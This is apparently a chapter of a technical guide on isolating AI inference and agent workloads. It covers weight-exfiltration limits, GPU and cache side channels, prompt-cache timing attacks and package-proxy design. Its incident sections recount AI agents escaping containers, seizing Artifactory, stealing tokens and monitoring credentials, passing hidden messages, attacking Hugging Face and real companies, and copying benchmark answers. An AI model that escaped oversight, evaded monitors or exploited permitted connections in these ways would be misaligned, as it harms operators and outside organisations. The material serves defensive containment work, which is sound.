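Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced such limits in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold the company's model weights, but gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected, so in 2025 they were evidently not yet that low. The company also reports a more immediate benefit, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why. It adds that weights may eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection.

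A low cap is difficult to set because paying customers need a lot of data too. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text per day. A cap at that level would let the running example's 140 GB out in under three and a half hours. The operator can lower the cap by compressing the text before it passes the limiting device, since text generally compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further and suggests that the most capable models might only answer questions with a fixed number of bits. A weaker model outside the strict limit would ask the questions and write the full reply. This resembles the engine with eight possible answers. How much quality users would lose probably depends heavily on the task.

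Rinberg and colleagues leave the replies at full length and check whether the model produced them. The server outside the engine logs each prompt, each reply and the random seed used for sampling. A separate, trusted verification server picks some records at random and runs the same model on them with the same seed. An uncompromised engine would have produced the same tokens almost every time. Small rounding differences between GPU runs cause occasional mismatches, so the verifier estimates how likely each token is given such differences and flags the implausible ones. It can process a whole reply in one parallel pass, which is faster than generating it.

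An intruder who wants to avoid detection then has to hide data in the rounding differences. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. If that factor held for the running example, the 76 days would become about 42 years. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a slow enough theft may not be worth the effort, because the model could be obsolete before the copy is complete.

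The scheme requires a verification server and logs that the intruder can't tamper with, a random selection the intruder can't predict, and no side channels. The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as below 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻²% in the list of contributions. The abstract's figure would allow up to a hundred times as many false alarms to investigate.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that an operator can apply after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In experiments with four models, the test quickly caught every engine that ignored the seed and sampled its own tokens. Within 250 replies, it missed some attackers who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token and ten replies per second, copying 140 GB would take more than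 a century, but leaking a 128-bit key would take only five replies. The operator can keep keys out of the engine, but not customers' prompts, because the engine needs them to generate replies.

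## Sharing GPUs and processors across the boundary

The engine processes every customer's prompts on a GPU, but the mechanisms described so far mostly restrict what a program does on the main processor. A GPU has its own memory and page tables, depends on a large driver in the host kernel, and can read main memory without involving the processor. When two customers share a GPU or a processor, one may also learn something about the other from timing alone.

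### One command from the engine to the GPU

Suppose the clinic's harness sends the engine a prompt of 2,000 tokens. At 4 bytes per token, a worker process has to copy 8 kilobytes from main memory to its GPU and then start the calculation.

1. When the worker started, it opened a device file, which represents the GPU in Linux, and used ioctl calls to ask the driver for GPU memory. The driver chose free memory and entered it in a GPU page table that belongs to this worker alone.
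2. The worker now calls NVIDIA's CUDA library, which writes a copy command into a queue. Once the driver has set up the queue, the library can usually add commands without a system call.
3. The GPU fetches the 8 kilobytes from main memory itself, which is called direct memory access (DMA). On the way, a hardware unit called the IOMMU translates the address and refuses any page that the driver has not opened to this device.
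4. The next command starts a GPU program that multiplies the weights with the input. The GPU's memory unit translates each address through the worker's page table, which keeps the program out of other processes' GPU memory.
5. The GPU writes the result where the worker can read it and signals that it has finished.

The GPU driver is the largest addition to the trusted computing base. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Linux GPU driver with more than three million lines of code. It also cites Google's count for 2023, in which GPU drivers accounted for four of nine previously unknown flaws that gave attackers extra privileges on Android. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* says that NVIDIA's driver has hundreds of ioctl commands without public documentation. Edera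 sells GPU isolation and so has a commercial interest here, but hundreds is still many more than the 30 ioctls that Firecracker's filter allows.

Metzger and colleagues moved a GPU driver out of the kernel into an ordinary process. The kernel still managed the GPU's page tables, and the driver's time-critical interrupt handlers ran in their own sandboxes. GPU computations took 7.9% longer on average and 48.2% longer in the worst case. They used an experimental Arm machine with a small Mali GPU, so the slowdown on a data-centre GPU could be quite different.

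Data in GPU memory can also outlast the program that wrote it. Freeing memory normally only marks it as available, so the next program can read the old contents unless the driver or hardware clears them first. The best-known case is LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. On some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could read what another had left in the GPU's small, fast local memory. Trail of Bits used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. It did not find the problem on NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple fixed the problem in what were then its newest chips, Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory between programs.

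A GPU that writes 2 terabytes per second can clear 80 gigabytes of memory in 40 milliseconds, so an operator should require clearing whenever a GPU passes from one customer to another.

### Five ways to attach a GPU

| Arrangement | What it protects | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through with an IOMMU | The host and its other guests | A guest that controls its GPU | A whole GPU for each guest |
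| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Each partition's memory and computing time | Programs in other partitions | Fixed shares that nobody else can use when idle |
| gVisor's filter | The host kernel, apart from the driver calls it forwards | The program in the sandbox | Support for selected GPUs and drivers only |
| Proxy process | The driver and the GPU | Anyone who can only send requests | Clients cannot run their own GPU programs |
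| Confidential GPU | Weights and prompts while in use | The machine's owner and administrators | Special hardware; encrypted transfers |

With pass-through, a virtual machine gets an entire GPU and runs the driver in its own kernel. LinuxInsider, a trade publication, describes the performance as near-native. The IOMMU limits the GPU to that guest's memory, so a driver bug should expose only the guest.

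*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an IOMMU can't protect a driver that doesn't check its device's data. The attack used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that clouds also rent out, an unprivileged program corrupted its own GPU page table and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then read another process's encryption keys and model weights. It also gained administrator rights on the host, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU had correctly restricted the GPU to the buffers it shares with the driver, but the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. In a pass-through arrangement the driver runs in the guest, so the same mistake should give the attacker control of only the guest.

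The driver could copy such values into private memory and check the copy, as the rule for memory shared between compartments already requires. Error-correcting memory makes the bit flips harder to exploit. It slows these GPUs by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of their memory, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. It is not a complete defence, because *GPUThor* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks on GPUs that have it. Both attacks target GDDR6 memory. When Lin and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated one on the HBM memory in large data-centre GPUs, such as the 80-gigabyte ones the running example would probably use.

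NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units and share of memory. A program in one partition can't address another's memory or take its computing time. When operators assign the partitions to containers, however, all the containers use the same kernel driver.

The partitions also share some hardware. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied the GH200, which combines a processor with a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data from main memory to GPU memory. All partitions share the counters that trigger these moves. Two cooperating programs in different partitions used the counters to pass data at about 8,500 bits per second, with a 1.5% error rate. Another channel, which used delays in the shared driver, was almost as fast but worked in only about half of the runs.

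The same delays let a spy identify which of 20 language models its neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the spy's training data came from a different provider's machine. For a small model that handled one request at a time, the spy could estimate the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, partly because the leak is coarse. That is a fair answer to a customer who fears that a neighbour will read their prompts, since nobody recovered any text, but it does not address confinement, where the sender cooperates with the receiver. At 8,500 bits per second, a program could pass 50 kilobytes of invoices to another partition in 47 seconds, or 140 GB of weights in about four years. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a covert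 channel between partitions that predates the GH200 finding and uses a shared cache of address translations.

gVisor takes the opposite approach and leaves the GPU as it is. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the Sentry copies the arguments of each ioctl into its own memory, translates any pointers and file descriptors, and forwards the call to the host's driver. It blocks every call that is not on a list for that exact driver version. The developers call the overhead negligible, which is plausible because the GPU's calculations never pass through the Sentry. But a flaw in a forwarded call remains exploitable, and gVisor doesn't check the buffers used for DMA. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, explicitly excluded any extra isolation between GPU programs. gVisor also does not expose the device files that control MIG, so an operator can't simply combine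 the two.

Containers need another piece of privileged software, which attaches the GPU before the contained program starts. NVIDIA's version, the Container Toolkit, has had serious flaws. In September 2024 NVIDIA patched a time-of-check race that could let a malicious container image reach the host's files. The patch was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in February 2025. In July 2025 it fixed a separate flaw that could give a malicious image administrator rights on the host. In all three cases the attacker could escape the container without attacking the GPU, so anyone who runs other people's images needs to update this tool as promptly as the driver.

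Many programs that use a GPU need only a model's answers. A proxy process can own the device and accept only model requests from them. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, the operator can either expose the GPU inside the sandbox or route the agent's model requests to a local server that owns the GPU. Exposing the GPU gives the agent access to the driver's ioctls and all the kernel code behind them, even if, as NVIDIA says, it requires no change to the sandbox's file, network or system-call policies. The agent doesn't get this access when its requests go through the local server instead.

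In the running example, the engine already works as a proxy. The harnesses send it token numbers and the tool sandboxes have no GPU, so a customer would have to take over the engine before attempting any of the attacks above. After a takeover, the proxy offers no protection because the engine holds both customers' prompts.

Confidential-computing GPUs are meant for an operator who doesn't trust the owner of the machine. A virtual machine whose memory the host can't read, as in Airlock, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, and the hardware blocks the host from accessing the GPU memory in use. The GPU also signs a statement about its firmware, which the operator can check before sending the weights. Encrypting transfers should only slightly slow an engine whose weights stay in GPU memory, but have a larger effect on one that keeps moving its KV cache to main memory and back.

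Confidential computing has gaps too. Lin and colleagues cite work in which the metadata of messages between the processor and GPU leaked information, and they say it is unknown how confidential computing would affect their own attack. It also wouldn't isolate the two customers from each other, because one protected engine would still hold both their prompts.

### Leaks through the main processor

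The harnesses, brokers and tool sandboxes run on the ordinary server, where their microVMs share processor cores and caches. A cache holds recently used data close to the core. A program can fill part of a shared cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time its own accesses to that data. Slow accesses show which parts of the cache the other program used. If the other program's cache use depends on a secret, such as an encryption key, the pattern of slow accesses can reveal the secret.

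Speculative execution gives an attacker more influence over that pattern. A processor predicts which way a branch in a program will go and executes instructions on that path before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. An attacker who can steer the predictions may get another program to load data at an address that depends on a secret, and then work out the secret from the cache.

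Metzger and colleagues explain that processors normally prevent a program from influencing speculative execution in a different address space, but offer no such protection within a single address space. Agache and colleagues warned about this weakness when several customers' programs run in one process.

One defence is to give each customer separate cores. Alex Zenla of Edera told LinuxInsider that this, together with a separate kernel, mitigates attacks through caches and branch predictors. (Guillotine, a proposed design discussed later, also runs a model and its supervisor on separate cores.) Separate cores help with the caches inside each core, but the cores on one chip usually share a larger cache too. Strict separation therefore requires hardware that can partition that cache, or a second processor. Separate cores also waste capacity, because the clinic's cores sit idle while the clinic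 is closed.

If customers take turns on a core, the host can flush the caches and the prediction records at each switch. The share of time lost is the number of switches per second multiplied by the time it takes to flush and refill. If that takes 50 microseconds, 1,000 switches per second take up 5% of the core's time, and 100 switches take up 0.5%. Flushing can't help while two programs run at the same time on different cores.

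An operator with two customers can reserve a few cores for each. With a thousand customers, there are too few cores to do this, so flushing is the realistic choice.

### Timing leaks from a shared prompt cache

A customer can exploit another timing leak by sending requests to the service, without running any code on the machine. When an engine reuses the KV cache of an earlier prompt that began with the same tokens, it skips part of the work, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. If all customers share this cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast first token can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

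In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services had this problem. They generated prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. After sending one of these prompts, they sent a second whose first 95% was identical and measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a result as caching only if a statistical test rejected "no caching" at a significance level of 10⁻⁸, which made false alarms very unlikely. They first sent both prompts from a single account, then from two accounts in the same organisation, and finally from accounts in different organisations.

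Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected prompt caching at eight, and seven of those, including OpenAI for one of its models, shared a cache among all customers. The true number of providers caching prompts may have been higher, because the test found no caching at DeepSeek, which openly used a prompt cache. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, so the count is no longer current.

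Confirming a guess about a whole prompt is much easier than reading an unknown one. Reconstructing a prompt step by step requires detecting one additional cached token at a time, which Gu and colleagues could not do reliably. Other researchers did better in the laboratory. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks with success rates of 89% to 99% that needed roughly 110 to 300 requests per recovered token.

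Those rates probably overstate the danger on a busy server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the signal on a vLLM server with real users. The gap between cached and uncached prompts, divided by the spread of the timings, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two artificial clients added load. Abu Bakar does not regard load as a defence, and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour, which is common on a server with two customers.

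The usual fix is a separate cache for each customer. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to engines looking up stored prompts by their tokens alone. Adding a secret value for each customer, called a salt, to the lookup prevents one customer's prompt from matching another's. The engine has to choose the salt based on the connection a request arrives on.

Estimates of the slowdown vary. Chu and colleagues found that the first token took 2.3% to 8.9% longer to arrive for a model with 13 billion parameters and 8.3% to 38.9% longer for one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. Reuse between users depends heavily on the workload, and ranged from 9% to 63% in three collections of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined. Gu and colleagues had expected little slowdown, on the grounds that different users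 rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings.

For the accounting firm and the clinic, the overhead should be close to zero. Their prompts share only the operator's standing instructions, so the engine computes and stores the KV cache for those instructions twice. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, each token's KV cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes (keys and values, 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head, 2 bytes each). If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, the second copy takes about 0.66 GB of the 180 GB available.

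Operators with more overlap could delay replies instead. Delaying every cached reply would remove the speedup that customers notice, so Yan and Zhang delay only some. Their software counts how many different continuations customers have tried after a sensitive beginning. Above a limit, it holds back the whole reply so that its timing resembles that of an uncached prompt, while the GPU goes on to other work. Unlike separate caches, this method relies on the attacker needing many guesses. An attacker who already knows the rest of a clinic's prompt and only wants to find out which of ten diagnoses it contains may succeed before reaching the limit.

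### Whether the two customers may share a GPU

Sharing is defensible with separate caches, because neither customer can run code on the GPU. The remaining danger is that one customer takes over the shared engine. A second engine would prevent this, and it doesn't necessarily require four more GPUs.

At 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, the weights need 70 GB, so two copies fit in the space of one. Each customer gets its own engine on two of the four GPUs, which leaves 90 GB per customer for the KV cache and working memory. The speed of generating a reply depends mostly on how fast each GPU can read its share of the weights. That share is still 35 GB, so a single reply should take about as long as before. Neither customer can use the other's GPUs when they are idle. The operator also has to test whether the 8-bit model still answers well enough.

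MIG would be a worse way to divide the same hardware, because half of an 80 GB GPU has 40 GB of memory, and a 16-bit copy of the weights would leave only 5 GB for everything else.

Each engine should run in its own full virtual machine, with its two GPUs passed through and its own processor cores. An intruder in the clinic's engine would then find the weights and the clinic's prompts, but not the accounting firm's prompts. The links between GPUs can still leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) sent more than 70 kilobits per second between two GPUs by creating congestion on NVIDIA's interconnect, and saw leakage even between virtual machines on Google Cloud. If the server can't give each pair of GPUs its own link, an intruder in one engine may be able to tell when the other is busy. Customers who can't accept that risk need separate servers.

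If the 8-bit model is too inaccurate for the clinic, the operator should buy four more GPUs or tell both customers that they share an engine. An operator with thousands of small customers will have to share GPUs among them, giving each customer a salt and running no customer code on the device. Customers who want to run their own GPU programs should get whole GPUs.

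## Connecting the contained system to tools and networks

The tool brokers in the running example have to reach a mail provider and a database outside the operator's machines. The Python programs that the model writes often need libraries that their sandbox lacks. If the operator permits another connection for each of these needs, the isolation can be lost without any single mechanism failing.

Every destination that a contained program is allowed to contact becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the program takes over a package server that it can send requests to, it can reach whatever the server can reach, even if a firewall blocks the program's own access to the internet. The same applies to the package server's destinations, so the operator has to trace the connections outwards until they lead to no new machines.

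Suppose a hostile program has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one service. If it can contact five services that each have internet access, its chance of getting out is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If it must get through two services in a row, its chance is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The 2% is invented, and both results hold only if the flaws are independent, which they often aren't (one stolen administrator password may open both services). Still, the example shows why an operator should permit few destinations and put more than one barrier in front of each.

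### Five ways to supply what a program needs

| Arrangement | What the contained program can do | What joins the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Use what is already inside | Nothing further |
| Read-only snapshot | Read files that somebody copied in beforehand | Whatever prepared the files |
| One-way transfer | Receive data or send it, but not both | The one-way device and the software at each end |
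| Filtering proxy | Send requests that a program on the boundary checks and forwards | The proxy and everything it can reach |
| Allowlist | Connect directly to named hosts | Every host on the list, and whatever those hosts do for their users |

A snapshot and a caching proxy look the same to a program that installs a common library. If the library is missing, a snapshot returns "not found", but a caching proxy requests it from the public registry, so the contained program causes an outside request and chooses part of its content. If a package name may have 64 characters from an alphabet of 38, each request carries up to 64 × log₂ 38, or about 336 bits. Even if the proxy has no flaws, anyone who can read the registry's logs could receive 50 kilobytes of invoices in about 1,200 requests.

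One-way transfer usually relies on a data diode, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiver has no way to request lost data, so the sender repeats transmissions or adds error-correcting codes. An inward diode can deliver packages to a machine that must not leak anything, though the packages may still be malicious. An outward diode suits logs, because an intruder on the log server cannot use it to reach the contained system. Neither is enough on its own for a chat service, which must receive prompts and send replies.

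Allowlists are the easiest of the five to set up and the easiest to overestimate, because a host name reveals little about what the host offers. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 reached GitHub, copied the benchmark's own repository and read the answers. The model did this without escaping containment. Sites like GitHub host content from millions of strangers, and many also accept uploads or run their users' programs. An allowlist entry should therefore specify the operation and the object as well as the host, which in practice requires a proxy or broker that can check them.

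### Credentials the contained program never holds

A tool broker can keep access tokens from a harness just as OpenSSH's monitor keeps the private key from its child process. When customer A's harness reports the total of the unpaid invoices, the request takes this route:

1. The harness calls `send_total` with a contact and an amount. It sends no token because it has none.
2. The broker checks both values and the daily limit.
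3. It looks up the contact's address, adds the access token, and sends the message over an encrypted connection to the mail provider, the only outside host it may contact.
4. It reads the provider's reply, discards everything except whether the message went out, and returns "sent" or "refused".

An intruder in the harness can still misuse the operation up to ten times a day, but only until the operator closes the connection. A stolen token would have worked from any machine until somebody revoked it, and the intruder could have passed it on.

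Some unmodified programs will not start without a key. The operator can give them a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. The proxy must do this only for requests to the host that issued the key. Otherwise, a program could send the placeholder to a server it controls and obtain the real key there.

Brokers protect only the operator's own credentials. A program with internet access can look for credentials that other people have left exposed, and OpenAI's agents did so repeatedly in 2026.

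### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the attack on Hugging Face is the fullest account of how a permitted destination can defeat a sandbox. Much of it relies on OpenAI's own statements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site, and OpenAI limited their inquiry to the attack itself.

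OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can develop working exploits, with the usual safeguards switched off. Its research environment gave each run its own container with a command line, Python and a way to install packages, and controlled the network separately from the container. The containers had no direct route to public package registries, so they used Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages and keeps copies. OpenAI hosted Artifactory itself, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache.

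The separate containers were supposed to keep the agents apart, but in May agents passed messages to each other without any break-in. On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own, using the credential OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's timeline calls this a reader credential, but it evidently allowed some writing. Compartments can pass messages through any service where one can change something that another can see.

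OpenAI had also relied on Artifactory, the package service, to fetch only packages. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in it to contact other hosts on the internet, partly with the help of information from the notes. WebCache failed the same day. Agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face tokens that their owners had exposed publicly, used them to write to the site, and deployed a small relay program on its hosting service. Five minutes later one of the agents was using the relay for a web search. Because Hugging Face runs its users' programs, letting agents write to it through WebCache amounted to letting them reach much of the web.

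The next assumption was that the shared credential would give its holder only limited rights. On June 26, ExploitGym agents used another previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access with the credential, and they soon ran their own commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

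Artifactory became unavailable on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. The next day responders took the server offline after finding that agents had administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted which requests agents could send. These changes dealt with the known flaws, but others remained. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents were on the internet again. They also restored the message board that day by writing their messages into folder names.

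On July 9 two agents independently gained root access (full administrator rights) on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, so the boundary around the container had failed as well. The second agent tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The controls presumably worked because they ran outside the machine the agent had taken over. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the controls allowed.

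Also from July 9, an agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one that agents had prepared. The substitute kept the original's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

With internet access, agents found 14 valid Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 13, they took over OpenAI's Artifactory again and stole its key for signing administrator tokens.

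Artifactory's own container was the last barrier between the package service and the rest of the research infrastructure. On July 19, agents broke out of it through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel and gained root access on the host machine. In a separate run, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used it to make themselves administrators. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager that day, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Operators should store a monitoring system's credentials where the programs it monitors cannot reach them.

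OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read the secrets at 14:43 and gained root access on the machine at 15:59. If OpenAI had required its staff to clear the alert or pause the runs within 30 minutes, as it later did for its new monitoring system, it would probably have prevented both steps. Agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory 54 days earlier.

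### More than the proxy failed

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on July 21. It said that the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the agents left it through an unknown flaw in the package proxy. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's disclosures at the time that the sandbox design was not the problem.

The technical report shows that better patches for one product would not have been enough. Agents used at least four separate flaws in Artifactory, and WebCache had been a second way out in May. Containers failed on July 9 and again on July 19. OpenAI's staff had warnings around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5.

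The report doesn't describe any escape from a virtual machine to the physical host. But it adds little to the case for or against microVMs, because OpenAI didn't require them for these research workloads until July 20, almost three weeks after Bhardwaj's talk in their favour.

The technical report shows that the monitoring worked at least three times, but the first two alerts didn't lead OpenAI to keep the evaluations stopped. Before the report came out, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that OpenAI's first account gave the impression of an environment with no monitoring at all.

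### Whether the package service was necessary

Keirstead's other criticism, that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary", has held up better. He said the agents could have requested packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would then put the files in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly place the whole environment behind a data diode.

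OpenAI's defence is that some workloads needed packages or web pages, and that its controls balanced security with usefulness given what it knew of the threat. Large training runs probably need more libraries than a human reviewer could approve one at a time. But a large snapshot would have met most of that need without a server that fetches packages at an agent's request. Within days of discovering the attack, OpenAI blocked access to Artifactory and then removed it from this environment.

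The later controls go well beyond that removal. OpenAI now designs its network so that one compromised workload or supporting service cannot by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. An operator can check a network diagram for this property by assuming that each component in turn is compromised and tracing its connections.

According to the technical report, one set of network controls surrounds each high-risk sandbox, and an independent set surrounds the cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect path to the internet, except for a cached service that some workflows need. That cache is also a permitted destination, so it belongs to the trusted computing base, as Artifactory did.

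OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and gave a new model's hacking ability as another reason for them. OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Only testing can establish how well the controls resist a determined agent.

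### Connections left open by mistake

Other companies found that their models had attacked real organisations through connections left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six runs, across three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

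Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. According to its follow-up assessment, the incident dates from January 2026 and came from the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. Nobody had noticed the problem for about half a year. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had the same problem in Irregular's environment. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. EDRM notes that Meta has not released a full report.

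Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to a human oversight and says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Both rates measure how often models did damage through the open connection, not how often an environment is misconfigured. Irregular never gave a total count. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that an outside reader could not falsify anything in Irregular's post.

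Anthropic stresses that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited a novel flaw. The difference matters to a builder because a stronger sandbox would not have helped Anthropic, and checking the network settings would not have revealed the unknown flaws in Artifactory. Whether the models should have stopped on their own is a separate question, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its early claim that its models simply believed they were in a simulation.

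The UK's AI Security Institute had a third kind of failure, in a test where it deliberately gave its agents live internet access. Once a test has open internet access, little besides instructions and monitoring protects outsiders. The institute named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The evaluation began on July 25. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute contained the activity about an hour later.

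*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. Anthropic also asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Anthropic's own computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

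### Package access in the running example

The tool sandboxes in the running example start without network access and should stay that way. To provide libraries, the operator adds a package importer, a separate microVM that is allowed to contact one public registry and holds no customer data or credentials.

1. Once a week, the importer downloads a fixed list of 300 packages. The list gives each file's exact version and digest. It includes only versions at least 14 days old, in ready-built form so that the importer doesn't run their installation scripts.
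2. The importer checks the digests and writes the packages to a virtual disk. The operator then deletes the microVM.
3. The host attaches the disk to each new tool sandbox as read-only blocks.
4. The model's program loads what it needs. If a library is missing, the program fails with an ordinary error.

The two-week delay protects against malicious packages that are detected soon after release. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the about one hour it was available. The delay also holds back security fixes, which would normally be a reason to avoid it. It is reasonable here because each sandbox has no network, holds only one task's files and is deleted afterwards.

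If a malicious package gets through anyway, it can read that task's invoices and falsify the total. The result type allows the package to send back at most 26.6 bits.

At 10 MB per package, the disk takes 3 GB. Sharing one copy between the accounting firm and the clinic would bring back the timing leak through the host's page cache, so each customer gets its own copy, for a total of 6 GB. A thousand customers would need 3 TB. The operator could then share one copy and bypass the page cache, but reads would be slower.

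The harness can request a missing library for the next snapshot. It should choose the name from the registry's index rather than send free text, because a person or another program will read the request. If the index has 500,000 names, a request carries at most 19 bits of information. A member of the operator's staff reviews the additions once a week. This is slow but manageable for a service that mostly does spreadsheet arithmetic.

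Before admitting customers, the host runs a test program in each compartment. The program tries to contact a public address and every other compartment. If it makes any connection that the design doesn't permit, the service stays offline. The tool sandboxes are the easiest to check because they have no network card, so a mistaken firewall rule can't connect them to anything.

The brokers do not pass OpenAI's single-compromise test. An intruder in customer A's broker gets the mail token and a connection to a provider that delivers to anyone, and can bypass the ten-message limit inside the broker. The host firewall can restrict the broker to that provider but can't read the encrypted traffic. The operator should therefore request a send-only token, which keeps the intruder out of existing mail, and ask the provider to enforce the daily limit and deliver only to the eight approved recipients.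 If the provider can't enforce these limits, a second, separately isolated broker can hold the token and repeat the checks before sending anything.

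## Designing for a model that pursues goals of its own

The compartments, interfaces and network rules of the running example are designed on the assumption that whatever is inside a compartment is hostile. That assumption is enough to decide what each compartment may reach, but three other questions depend on what the model is trying to do: how many attempts the boundary has to withstand, whether removing a reason to attack would help, and how far the operator can trust whoever reads the model's output.

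### What "its own goals" can mean

If the Python program that adds up the invoices needs a library that its sandbox lacks, the model may look for a way to reach the public registry, and stop trying once it has the total. In that case, its goal comes from the task, but it pursues that goal beyond the task's limits.

The model may instead have a learned goal of testing the network boundary whenever a tool fails, in any task, because doing so earned reward in training. Or it may have a lasting aim to leave the sandbox, whatever the task, and so probe the boundary even when it has every library it needs and behave well when it expects somebody to be watching.

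The remedy depends on why the model attacks. If it attacks only to finish its task, supplying the library it needs removes the reason. If it attacks because of a goal it learned in training, the training needs to change. Neither remedy is reliable against a model with a lasting aim, because a model that behaves well under observation would also pass the tests meant to show that the new training worked.

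### What OpenAI's agents were after

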